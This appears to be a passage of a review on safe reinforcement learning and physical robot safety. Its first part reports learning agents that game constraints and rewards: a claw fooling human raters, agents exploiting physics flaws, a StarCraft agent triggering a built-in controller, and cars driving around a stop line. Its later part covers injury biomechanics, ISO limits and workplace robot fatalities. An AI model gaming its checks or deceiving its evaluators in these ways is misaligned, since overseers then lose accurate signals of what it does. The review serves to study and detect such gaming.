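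Other driving rules have gaps that a learner could use, though there is no report of one doing so. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving policies, a car is not at fault if it is stationary at the moment of contact with another vehicle, so it could brake to a halt in front of a lorry, be hit, and keep a clean record. CARLA has the opposite rule and counts rear-end collisions as infractions by the car in front, as Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) note in *CaRL*.

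### Walking without feet, and other near misses

Simulated agents are good at finding movements that nobody planned for. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from the researchers who saw it. In one, a team wanted a humanoid to discover as many ways of moving as possible, sorted by the share of time each foot touched the ground. The team expected values near zero to be impossible, but the humanoid reached them for both feet by falling over and sliding along on its hips with its torso and hands in the air.

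An earlier search program produced a similar trick, in which a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved without putting its feet down. Users of CRAX's leg-raising task therefore have good reason to check whether the robot has flipped over.

Neither robot was breaking or dodging a constraint, though. The researchers wanted to vary foot contact. The humanoid could slide only because the team had removed the usual rule that ends an episode when the torso drops too low. In this case, a crude physical limit would have prevented the behavior.

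Agents in a hide-and-seek experiment came closer to gaming a constraint. The hiders first won by grabbing a wall and backing away forever across an endless floor, so the researchers enclosed the play area and penalised agents that left it. The seekers then learned to climb over barricades using ramps. The hiders responded by pushing a ramp into a corner at an angle that exploited a flaw in the simulated physics, which sent the ramp through the wall and out of reach. The boundary penalty applied only to agents, so removing the ramp brought no penalty, much like pushing a block through the unpenalised hazards in CRAX. No person or fragile object was at risk, and Dharna and colleagues don't report how often the behaviour occurred.

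In the best-known case of gaming in robotic manipulation, a claw learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. This fooled the people whose judgements supplied the reward, but the case involved no safety limit.

### When the learner's own estimate is wrong

A learner can also violate a sound cost rule if it underestimates an action's cost. Suppose the limit is 25 and there are 100 risky actions, each with a true expected cost of 30. The learner's predictions are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 4. About 11 of the 100 will have a predicted cost below 25. If risky actions earn more reward than safe ones, a learner that picks the highest-reward action it predicts to be within the limit will choose one of those 11, which qualify only because the learner underestimated their costs.

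Gao and colleagues argue that the underestimates of cost they measured cause violations by making high-reward actions that break the constraint look safe. Their remedy, which adds an artificial cost near remembered trouble spots, reduced violations substantially. This fits their explanation, but the extra cost would probably reduce violations even if prediction errors weren't leading the agent to those spots.

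Errors of this kind tend to correct themselves. The environment still returns a cost of 30, so the prediction improves, and a Lagrangian method raises its penalty weight because it works from the measured total. On a real robot, the correction comes after the breach, which may already have caused damage.

The correction disappears when the simulator is a learned model. In another of Dharna and colleagues' cases, researchers trained a controller for the game Doom entirely inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The controller found a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing and put out fireballs that had begun to form, which doesn't happen in the real game. If damage from fireballs had been the cost, the recorded cost would have been as wrong as the predicted one, and nobody would have found out until the controller played the real game.

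### Leaning on a safety filter

Many recent systems leave safety entirely to a filter that overrides the policy. In *FAITH* (2026), for example, the task policy has no safety term in its reward and learns to work with the actions the filter allows. This raises the question of what such a policy learns about danger.

It may learn very little. If the filter turns every dangerous proposal into the same safe action, the learner gets the same return whether it proposed the dangerous action or the safe one, so it has no reason to prefer the safe one. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a test of this in a two-player version of the game Snake, with a filter that blocks moves likely to end in a collision. The agents in the table had rewards that encouraged them to cut off the other snake, and each figure is the number of wins in 1,000 games:

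| Training | Filter off in the test | Filter on in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 870 | 913 |
| Filter | 698 | 906 |
| Strict filter, with a penalty for each blocked move | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive filter, with a penalty for each blocked move | 741 | 925 |

All four agents do about equally well with the filter on. When it is off, the agent that trained with a filter wins 172 fewer games than the one that trained without one, and collides more. Penalising blocked moves recovers part of the difference.

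*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) acknowledges that an agent may become dependent on its filter, but treats this as harmless if the filter stays on during deployment. That seems right with respect to gaming, since an agent that relies on a working filter hasn't evaded the constraint. Policies that train without a filter and get one later may keep proposing unsafe actions, according to earlier studies cited in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025). That paper also proves that training with a filter need not lower the performance a policy can eventually reach.

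Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend this kind of result to games between two robots. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter that blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. They also trained four-legged robots to race each other to a touchdown line, with the same filter in training and in use. In the game where both sides have the same task, their robots won more often than eight kinds of constrained or penalised learner.

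But "unsafe" in that game means touching the ground with the body, leaving the field or getting too close to the other robot. A filter that enforces those limits perfectly still allows any harm they don't cover, and the policy behind it has not learned to avoid that harm itself. When two robots collide, the one moving faster towards the other loses, so a robot could in principle win by stepping into a faster opponent's path, though Wu and colleagues don't report this happening.

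The closest example of a learner actively using a fallback controller comes from the video game StarCraft II. Dharna and colleagues describe agents whose rewards rose steadily, apparently because they were learning to fight. The agents had instead learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units, so that the game's built-in program took over and fought rather well. Something similar could happen with a robot if its backup controller does part of the job better than the policy. Triggering the backup would then earn reward, and training may favour near-emergencies.

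### Is a prohibition harder to game than a reward?

There is a reasonable case that constraints are harder to game than rewards. Rewards guide the agent's behaviour everywhere, so it may go far out of its way to reach a state whose reward is set too high. A constraint only rules things out, so a flaw in the cost rule matters only if it lets the agent earn more reward. Designers may also find prohibitions easier to write correctly. In introducing CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues similarly argue that many behaviours are easier to express as constraints than through rewards.

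Jaeger and colleagues' driving experiments support this view. An older method rewarded the car at every step for being at the right speed, and some policies learned to wait at green lights. The right speed at a red light is zero, so a car that sat through the short green phase could easily collect reward throughout the next red one. Jaeger and colleagues instead rewarded the car for completing the route and ended the episode at any collision or red-light violation. Waiting no longer gained the car any reward, and their final policy had far fewer collisions than the older method. But they also changed the reward and the training scale, so the improvement can't be attributed to the prohibitions alone.

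Osei's gridworld supports the same conclusion, since the agent gamed the reward and the cost mostly stopped it. So does the humanoid, which slid only after the researchers removed the height limit.

The stop line is the counterexample. The prohibition was simple and physical, and breaching it carried a large penalty, but the cars got around it because they had to pass through junctions to reach their waypoints. A flaw in a constraint does matter only if exploiting it helps the agent earn reward, but many flaws meet that condition when a robot has to travel to a goal.

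These cases seem to differ in how completely the constraint covers the behaviour it is meant to prevent. The humanoid's torso limit and a ban on collisions apply everywhere, but a stop line covers only one place, so a car can drive around it. To close this gap, Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through the junction on red by any route.

Penalising the harm itself also has limits. The Tartu cars had a penalty for collisions but none for ignoring stop signs, and they did stop at junctions when other vehicles were coming. Of 117 stop-sign violations that Sisask and colleagues watched, 62 per cent involved nobody the car needed to give way to. In another 24 per cent, the car gave way but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. Most of the violations were false alarms, but a stop-sign rule would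 still have been worth having for the rest.

### Why the list of cases is short

Years of constrained learning have produced only one clear case of an agent gaming its constraints in driving, a few near misses in simulated physics and a known loophole in a gridworld. One explanation is that gaming really is rare. Gigaflow is the best evidence for that, because CARLA's independent rule could have exposed the detour but detected almost nothing.

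But few studies include such a check. Sisask and colleagues caught the detour because a second simulator had a different rule and somebody looked at the violations one by one. In most benchmarks the cost is the only record of danger, so an agent that exploits a gap in the cost still scores well. Many of the simulated worlds are also too bare for gaming to do any damage.

Researchers who study gaming also tend to focus on faulty rewards rather than faulty constraints. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a faulty reward. The paper's method addresses the faulty reward and assumes that any constraints are well specified. This division of labour leaves faulty constraints unstudied. The short list is therefore weak evidence that constraints are robust, though the Gigaflow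 result is a reason not to assume that they are fragile.

At least for cars, safety can be measured independently of the constraint cost. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports both the number of collisions and the sudden change in a car's velocity at impact, which is one of the strongest predictors of injury in crashes between vehicles. Reporting this change alongside the cost would expose a policy that met its constraint by having fewer but harder crashes.

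A measure like this can also be used in training. In *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, Porav and Newman (2019) trained two policies to brake and steer when a crash was about to happen. One policy received a fixed penalty for any collision, and the other received a penalty based on models that predict injury severity from the change in velocity. Both did better than braking in a straight line, and the policy with the injury-based penalty did best.

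## What injury measurements say about speed, force and distance

Porav and Newman could train a braking policy on predicted injury because crash researchers had already measured how injury depends on a car's change in velocity. Robot researchers have less data, but their crash tests with dummies, impact tests on dead animal tissue and pain thresholds from volunteers are enough to work out roughly what a speed limit based on harm would look like. The limit would depend on the body part, the mass behind the robot's surface, the shape of that surface, and whether the person can move away.

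### Crash tests with robots

In *Requirements for Safe Robots*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009) tested a 14-kilogram robot arm designed to work next to people. At a crash-test centre of the German automobile club ADAC, the arm struck a standard car-crash dummy at up to 2 metres per second. Every reading for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the range that European car-safety testers colour green. The arm then struck a volunteer at up to 1.5 metres per second on the head and 2.7 on the chest, abdomen and shoulder, without causing injury.

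The peak of a blow to the dummy's head lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds. The motors could not take energy out of the arm in that time, so even an ideally fast collision detector made no difference to the readings. Stopping on contact therefore does not soften a hard, fast blow to the head, and its severity depends on the robot's speed at the moment of contact.

Haddadin and colleagues went on to test industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms against a simplified dummy head. The standard head-injury score, which the car industry calculates from the head's acceleration, stopped rising once the robot was heavy enough. The reason is that being hit by an enormously heavy robot is much the same as walking into a wall at that speed. If m_R is the robot's effective mass (the mass that takes part in the collision) and m_H is that of the head, the peak force, as a share of what an infinitely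 heavy robot would produce, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m_R}{m_R+m_H}}$$

An effective mass of 17 kilograms already gives 90 per cent of the maximum, so the largest robot, with an effective mass of about 1,870 kilograms, could add only the remaining 10 per cent.

The head-injury score comes from car crashes, and its main purpose is to separate life-threatening injuries from the rest. Haddadin and colleagues concluded that it is the wrong measure for robots and looked at broken bones instead. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, a heavy robot moving at 0.5 to 1 metre per second can break most of the bones in the face, while the forehead withstands about 2 metres per second. A blow at 1 metre per second may therefore break the upper jaw even though it is nearly harmless by the head-injury score.

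### Where it starts to hurt

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, sets force and pressure limits at a much milder harm, the onset of pain. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace these limits to earlier recommendations from German accident insurers and to a University of Mainz study. In that study, researchers slowly pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt.

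The Mainz study covered only slow pressing. For impacts lasting less than half a second, the specification doubles the limits, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one, but the limits for the skull, forehead and face stay the same.

Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, tested pressing and impacts on 112 working-age volunteers across 28 body sites, though each combination of site and contact type involved only 6 to 41 people. For pressing, an operator turned a crank that pushed a probe into the skin at 1 millimetre per second, and the volunteer pressed a switch when it became slightly painful. For impacts, a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms swung a little faster each time until the volunteer reported pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that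 they wouldn't tense up before an impact.

With a blunt, padded surface, the limits for impact averaged 1.8 times those for pressing, ranging from 1.1 to 2.7 times across the body. Doubling the pressing limit to get the impact limit is therefore about right on average, but it sets the limit rather too high at some sites.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A force limit is awkward to enforce directly, because the force only exists once the robot has hit someone. The specification therefore converts the force limit into a speed limit, using a model with two masses and a spring.

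The robot has effective mass m_R and moves at speed v. The body part has effective mass m_H and is at rest. Between them is the tissue, which the model treats as a spring of stiffness k. On contact the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until for an instant they move together. At that instant the tissue is most compressed and the force is at its peak. Momentum is conserved, so the common speed is

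$$v_*=\frac{m_R}{m_R+m_H}\,v$$

The kinetic energy that has disappeared from the motion by then is

$$\tfrac12 m_R v^2-\tfrac12(m_R+m_H)v_*^2=\tfrac12\,\mu v^2,\qquad \mu=\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

where μ is called the reduced mass. All of this energy is now in the spring. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k, so if F is the highest permitted force,

$$\tfrac12\,\mu v_{\max}^2=\frac{F^2}{2k}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad v_{\max}=\frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

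ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same formula by assuming that the two bodies don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues point out that the assumption is unnecessary, because any bounce comes after the peak force.

For a brief blow to the chest, the specification's values are F = 280 newtons and k = 25,000 newtons per metre, with an effective body mass of 40 kilograms. The permitted speed then depends on the robot:

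| Effective mass of the robot | Reduced mass | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 kg | 4.8 kg | 0.81 m/s |
| 10 kg | 8 kg | 0.63 m/s |
| 40 kg | 20 kg | 0.40 m/s |
| Very large | 40 kg | 0.28 m/s |

The last row is the wall case again, where the limit doesn't fall below 0.28 metres per second however heavy the robot is. A cap of 0.5 metres per second, like the one on the real H1 humanoid, is within the chest limit if 10 kilograms are behind the contact but above it if 40 kilograms are.

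Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for the Franka Panda, a common research arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms by the specification's rule. Their figures give a chest limit of 0.88 metres per second, about 9 per cent above the value in the first row. This is close enough for an illustration, but not for certifying a robot.

### One cap for the whole body

The 2006 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, allowed a robot to work alongside people if its tool moved at no more than 0.25 metres per second, or if it stayed below 80 watts of power or 150 newtons of static force. That speed is about what an object reaches after falling 3 millimetres. Haddadin and colleagues argue that the speed limit has no basis in biomechanics and was meant to give people time to get out of the way. They also found it more than ten times too strict for blunt impacts.

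The pain limits lead to a different complaint. These are the speeds that Zanella and colleagues' figures imply for the Panda arm:

| Body part | Free to recoil | Clamped |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Lower leg | 0.46 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| Chest | 0.88 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| Neck | 1.36 m/s | 0.29 m/s |
| Hand or fingers | 1.99 m/s | 0.31 m/s |

A cap of 0.25 m/s is too fast for contact with the face, even if the person can recoil, and about eight times stricter than necessary for a hand that is free to recoil. If pain counts as harm, the cap therefore allows some harmful contacts with the face and forbids harmless ones with the hand, and no other single speed cap would fix both errors. Haddadin and colleagues called the same cap excessively strict because they were counting fractures.

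The formula permits a higher speed for impacts to the neck than to the chest, mainly because the model gives the neck a small effective mass, so it moves away easily when struck. But the physicians who advised Behrens and colleagues refused to allow any tests on the neck muscle, because impacts there could affect nerves that control essential functions, with unpredictable results. The formula is based on pain, which is a poor guide to that kind of damage, and it permits a blow to the neck at walking pace.

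### Edges and points

The spring model assumes a blunt contact. A corner or a blade concentrates the same force on a smaller area, so the pressure is higher. If the designer starts from a pressure limit, the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area.

For cuts, researchers use dead tissue. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, swung a weighted pendulum into pigs' front paws, whose small side claws stood in for human fingers. They did this 1,080 times at glancing angles, at 1 to 2 metres per second, with a metal wedge, a metal edge or the rim of a thin sheet on the front. A second pendulum held the paw and recoiled like an arm. The table gives the lowest energies at which they found a cut or an abrasion with the heavier of two simulated arms, and the speed at which a robot with an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms would carry that energy:

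| Shape | Energy | Speed at 5.5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 2.68 J | 0.99 m/s |
| Thin sheet | 1.10 J | 0.63 m/s |
| Edge | 0.78 J | 0.53 m/s |

The speed limit for blunt contact with a free hand was 1.99 metres per second, nearly four times the speed at which the edge broke the skin. Kirschner and colleagues found that their glancing impacts allowed more than twice the energy of the perpendicular impacts in an earlier experiment, so an edge that hits square-on could cut at less than about 0.38 metres per second. That experiment, *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024), also found that lightweight robots rarely caused cuts or damage to bones and tendons when they moved at well under 0.5 metres per second.

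Even these figures may be too high for an edge, because some cuts occurred at the lowest mass and speed tested. Pig skin is also robust, and Kirschner and colleagues expect human thresholds to be no higher.

In practice, the shape of the contact depends on what the robot is holding. Besides drop tests, *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024) covered two ordinary tasks, driving screws and handling a circuit board. In these tests, the Phillips head or the board made contact with a substitute for a human hand, which was held against a wall. Picking up a screwdriver makes an arm much more dangerous without changing its joints or speed cap.

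### Force without speed

The largest errors come from clamping, where the person's body is against a wall or a table and cannot recoil. In the formula, m_H becomes infinite and the reduced mass rises to the robot's full effective mass. For a hand, which the standard treats as 0.6 kilograms, and a robot arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms, the reduced mass rises from 0.54 to 5.5 kilograms. This cuts the permitted speed by a factor of 3.2. A clamped contact also lasts longer, so the doubled force limit for brief impacts no longer applies, which halves the permitted speed. These two changes account for the drop from 1.99 to 0.31 metres per second in the table.

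ISO/TS 15066 makes only the second correction. It lowers the force limit for sustained contact but keeps the model in which the body part recoils. It would therefore permit about 1 metre per second against a clamped hand, three times the speed the clamped model allows. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the specification may underestimate the risk from clamping, especially for the neck, hands and arms. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park and colleagues, 2019) describes clamping and squeezing as the most common injuries from industrial robots.

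Clamping also removes the limit on how much a robot's mass can add to the force of an impact. In Haddadin and colleagues' simulations of impacts to a clamped forehead at 2 metres per second, the lightweight arm produced 3.5 kilonewtons, which did not break the bone, while the 2,350-kilogram robot produced 86.3 kilonewtons.

A robot can exert force through its momentum, but its motor can also keep pushing after contact, and then speed hardly matters. Haddadin and colleagues put the stiffness of the upper jaw at about 100,000 newtons per metre and its breaking force at 660 newtons, so the bone breaks once the robot has pressed it in by 6.6 millimetres. A robot moving at 5 centimetres per second, a fifth of the old cap, covers that distance in 0.13 seconds.

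The worst case is an arm that is almost straight. As the elbow straightens, the tip slows nearly to a stop while the force it can exert along the arm's length grows without bound, as in a bolt cutter. In a calculation for the lightweight arm, if nothing stopped the arm, it would break a clamped jaw that it touched anywhere in the last 27 centimetres before full stretch. A speed cap offers no protection, because the tip moves most slowly where it pushes hardest. Collision detection, which was useless against a fast blow, works well here. A fairly crude detector shrank the dangerous region to 2 centimetres.

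### Distance, and what changed in 2025

Industry can also prevent the contact. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) summarises the requirement that safety measures must either avoid collisions or keep contact force and pressure below the limits. Fences prevent collisions, as do laser scanners that slow or stop the robot as a person approaches.

With a scanner, the necessary distance depends on speed. The robot has to come to rest before the person arrives, so the gap must cover everything both of them travel in the meantime. If the person walks at speed v_h, the robot moves at v_r, the system takes time t_r to react, and the robot then brakes evenly over time t_b, the minimum gap is

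$$S=v_h\,(t_r+t_b)+v_r\,t_r+\tfrac12\,v_r\,t_b$$

before any allowance for sensor error or an outstretched arm. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the reaction takes 0.1 seconds, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.3 seconds to brake. The gap is then 0.89 metres. At 2 metres per second the same brakes need 0.6 seconds, and the gap grows to 1.92. Doubling the speed more than doubles the distance, whereas a benchmark's hazard circle has the same radius however fast the robot is going.

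ISO published a revised ISO 10218 in early 2025. ManufacturingTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) lists more precise requirements for safety functions and the integration of ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate document, among the main updates. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the part on robots themselves now divides them into two classes and specifies a test for the maximum force of a Class I robot. That part also covers cybersecurity where it affects safety.

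The revision also dropped the idea of a "collaborative robot" and now applies the word only to an application, meaning a specific robot with a specific tool doing a specific job. This is the right conclusion to draw from the screwdriver example, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to give a general-purpose learner one fixed cap. According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 standard includes the 2016 limits on force and pressure unchanged in an annex.

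### Does harm jump at the limit?

Ray and colleagues' case for a cost limit assumed that safety stops improving below some threshold. The volunteer data allow a direct test of that assumption for pain. Behrens and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the thresholds at each site. For a blunt impact on the back of the hand, the share of people who feel pain at force F is

$$p(F)=\frac{1}{1+(191/F)^{1/0.26}}$$

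with F in newtons. Half of people feel pain at 191 newtons. The proposed limit is 250. In the spring model force is proportional to speed, so the same curve describes what happens as a robot approaches its speed limit:

| Speed, as a share of the limit | Force | Share of people who feel pain |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 63 N | 1% |
| 50% | 125 N | 16% |
| 75% | 188 N | 48% |
| 100% | 250 N | 74% |
| 125% | 313 N | 87% |

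As speed increases, the share of collisions that hurt rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. The limit is near the top of the steep part because Behrens and colleagues chose the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, at which three in four people already feel pain. They chose that percentile because ISO/TS 15066 uses it for part of its own table. If a robot used to move at half its speed limit and a trained policy now moves it at exactly the limit, it still complies, but the share of collisions that hurt rises from 16 to 74 per cent.

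The risk of serious head injury also rises smoothly, but at much higher speeds. Haddadin and colleagues used a formula from car-safety research to convert their head-injury scores into probabilities. For impacts without clamping, the risk of a serious injury was at most about 0.15 per cent at speeds up to 2 metres per second. With the heaviest robot, it rose from 1.2 per cent at 2.9 metres per second to 3.6 per cent at 3.7 metres per second. That 28 per cent increase in speed adds 63 per cent to the kinetic energy and triples the risk.

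For this harm, a cap of 2 metres per second would be on the flat part of the curve, so a policy that always ran at the cap would add little risk. For pain in the face, the corresponding speed with a light arm is about 0.15 metres per second. Whether a threshold is a reasonable approximation therefore depends on which harm the designer wants to prevent, and the right threshold differs by more than a factor of ten between these two.

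### Whose pain?

Pain limits are themselves stand-ins for injury, and generally cautious ones. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the load at which pain begins. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han and colleagues (2022) tested volunteers up to the most pain they could bear. This took more force than ISO/TS 15066 permits, but very few of the volunteers had minor bruises. A robot that obeys the limits will therefore often be slower than avoiding injury requires, and Behrens and colleagues ask whether the lost productivity is justified.

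Some of the specification's numbers, however, look too high as limits on pain. Han and colleagues measured the onset of pain below the specification's values. Behrens and colleagues propose 110 newtons for a blunt impact on the breastbone, compared with the specification's 280 for the chest. Using 110 newtons in the worked example lowers the permitted speed for a robot with 10 kilograms behind the contact from 0.63 metres per second to 0.25. The old cap is therefore about right for this one case, although nobody derived it from biomechanics.

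The limits also depend on who volunteers. Behrens and colleagues set theirs for a workforce that is 70 per cent male, and men had higher thresholds at many sites. An impact of 110 newtons on the breastbone hurts about 61 per cent of men and 91 per cent of women, by their fitted curve. The data include no children or frail older people. Some separate tests cover children. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) describes one in which a 200-kilogram mobile robot ran into a child dummy fixed to a wall, at 2 and 6 kilometres per hour. But ISO (2025) lists access by the public as a special case in the scope of its new standard, along with molten metal and acids, and a household robot would always fall under that case.

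The limits have gaps even for healthy adults. Pain thresholds vary considerably within a few centimetres of skin, so Behrens and colleagues regard their limits as valid only for the points they tested, not for whole body regions. They also describe most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as preliminary, because they come from a literature survey rather than experiments. The model also covers only single collisions. Zanella and colleagues note that current standards contain little about prolonged contact, as when a robot and a person carry something together, where the harm might be a strained joint after a thousand repetitions.

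### Training against a limit on energy

A harm-based constraint can still be used in training. The simplest improvement would be to replace the speed cap with a cap on collision energy, ½μv². A speed cap gives a learner no incentive to change how it holds its arm, but an energy cap would let it move faster in poses that put less mass behind the likely point of contact. Those poses make the actual blow lighter, not just the calculated one, and engineers already program arms to use them. This is one of the few cases in which optimising against a constraint would encourage safer behaviour.

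A speed limit based on a robot's effective mass works only if that mass is right. ISO/TS 15066 estimates it as half the robot's moving mass plus the payload, whatever the pose. Zanella and colleagues find that this estimate is usually too high, which makes the robot slower than necessary, but that in some poses it is too low. A person programming a fixed movement might never use those poses. With a learner, the speed limit does nothing to discourage them because it is the same in every pose, and training will favour them if they suit the task.

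Zanella and colleagues also describe a reinforcement learning agent that learned to work within an *energy tank*, a software account from which the controller must draw all the energy it puts into the robot. The initial balance limits the total energy the robot can deliver during and after training. But it doesn't limit how fast the robot delivers that energy, so the robot can still release a dangerous amount in one sudden movement.

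## What injuries from deployed robots show

Accident records show how people come into contact with robots, while force and pain measurements describe what happens once they do. In the most common kind of accident, a machine has stopped, someone goes in to fix it, and it starts again, which has little to do with speed.

### Who gets hurt, and how

The best count of deaths comes from Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*. Layne searched the descriptions in a federal census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", read the matches, and confirmed 41 deaths in 26 years. Of the people who died, 35 were men, 32 worked in manufacturing, and at least 29 worked for employers with more than 100 staff. The categories below overlap:

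| Circumstance in the record | Deaths, out of 41 |
|---|---|
| The robot was a stationary one, such as a fixed arm | 34 |
| The robot touched the person while moving under its own power | 32 |
| Running equipment caught or compressed the person | 25 |
| Maintenance was under way | 24 |
| An object or piece of equipment struck the person | 5 |

Machines caught people five times as often as they struck them, and speed caps protect least against clamping. A cap based on brief blows to people who are free to move would therefore address the less common kind of death.

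Seventeen of the 24 maintenance records describe the job, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Maintenance appears in the records of 8 of the 19 deaths before 2005 and 16 of the 22 after. Layne treats these figures as lower bounds because the early descriptions are short, so the true share of maintenance deaths is probably higher than 24 in 41.

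A larger collection has the same pattern. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025) sorts 303 accident reports into seven types, and unexpected activation accounts for more than 60 per cent of the reports. Sensor and signal errors were more frequent in the later reports.

The main American source on nonfatal injuries is the severe injury reports collected by OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in the reports from 2015 to 2022. Fifty-four of the accidents involved stationary robots and resulted in 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and resulted in 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. The paper recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, since a system that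 detects only whole bodies may miss a finger in a gripper.

Later figures are patchier. A keyword search in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* returns 20 "robot" accidents between January 2019 and February 2024, nine of them fatal. But one of the nine died of natural causes, and one survivor got an arc-flash burn when a wrench touched a live part. An earlier search by NIOSH, the federal research institute for workplace safety, found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to ISHN's *OSHA in the age of robotics*. That is 20 more than Layne found over a longer period, so the total depends heavily on what the researcher counts as a robot. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024), a web page last updated in October 2026, still cites Layne, which suggests nobody has published a newer national count.

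### Five accidents and three kinds of limit

In individual cases, we can ask whether the robot would have violated a speed cap, a joint limit or a forbidden zone. The records seldom give speeds, so some of the answers are inferences.

In 2018, a 63-year-old worker went into a robotic cell, adjusted a sensor, and told the operator to restart the equipment to check that the fault had gone. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, relays OSHA's account that the worker watched two complete cycles and stepped into one robot's area during the third. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a frame that holds parts in place, where a probe pierced the skull. If the robot was repeating its program, its speeds and joint angles were the same in the third cycle as in the two harmless ones, and only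 the worker's position had changed.

In 1984, a die-cast operator with 15 years' experience entered a robot's working area, perhaps to clean up scrap metal, and the back of the robot pinned him against a steel post. According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, the robot stalled when it met his body but kept pressing on his chest. A colleague at the next station heard an air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look, and the operator died five days later. He had no outward signs of crushing, and X-rays showed no damage to bones or internal organs. Because the robot had stalled, its speed was roughly zero while it pressed on him, so it would have satisfied any speed cap.

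The steel post was meant to restrict the arm's movement, as a joint limit does, but the operator was trapped between it and the robot. CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985) reports that neither the operator nor the other workers seemed to have recognised the danger of a fixed post behind a moving robot.

In Michigan State University's *Case 404*, a 57-year-old maintenance technician was working on a fault in the third of three connected robot cells. She entered through that cell's gate and apparently stepped over a lowered door into the second cell. The first cell's robot then carried a part into the second cell and crushed her head against a fixture. The door programming was supposed to prevent the robots from the first and third cells from being in the second at the same time, but both were there. This was a failure of a zone rule, although the rule was presumably written to prevent collisions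 between robots. The second cell's own gate was still closed, so its interlock had not registered her entry.

*FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes a 2015 death at a water-bottling company in Washington State. A driverless, laser-guided forklift detected an obstruction, stopped and sounded an alarm. Investigators believe a worker bent or knelt under the raised forks to remove a piece of plastic without first pressing the emergency stop. He was outside the path the sensor covered. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed work by itself and the forks came down on him.

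In 2024, an 18-year-old entered a robotic enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot, as they should. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* reports that a coworker who didn't know anyone was inside then reset the machine from the control panel, and the teenager died.

| Accident | Speed cap | Joint limit | Forbidden zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted cell | Probably met, as in the two earlier cycles | Probably met | Met by the robot, which was in its own cell |
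| Steel post | Met while the robot was pressing | Met, and the device that enforced it did harm | Met by the robot |
| Weld line | Unknown | No sign of a breach | Breached |
| Forklift | No sign of a breach | No sign of a breach | Met, since the sensor's path was clear |
| Reset | Unknown | No sign of a breach | Triggered on entry, then cleared by a coworker |

The entries in the last column depend on whether the zone restricts the robot or people. Benchmarks mark an area the robot must stay out of, whereas factories fence off an area people must stay out of, so a robot inside its own fence never breaches the zone. In all five accidents, the robot would have breached a zone that moved with the person. But enforcing such a zone requires detecting where the person is, and in these cases the sensors were absent or pointed elsewhere, or someone had overridden them. The technician on the weld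 line got past a working gate by coming in through the neighbouring cell, much as the simulated cars in Tartu got past a stop line by driving round it.

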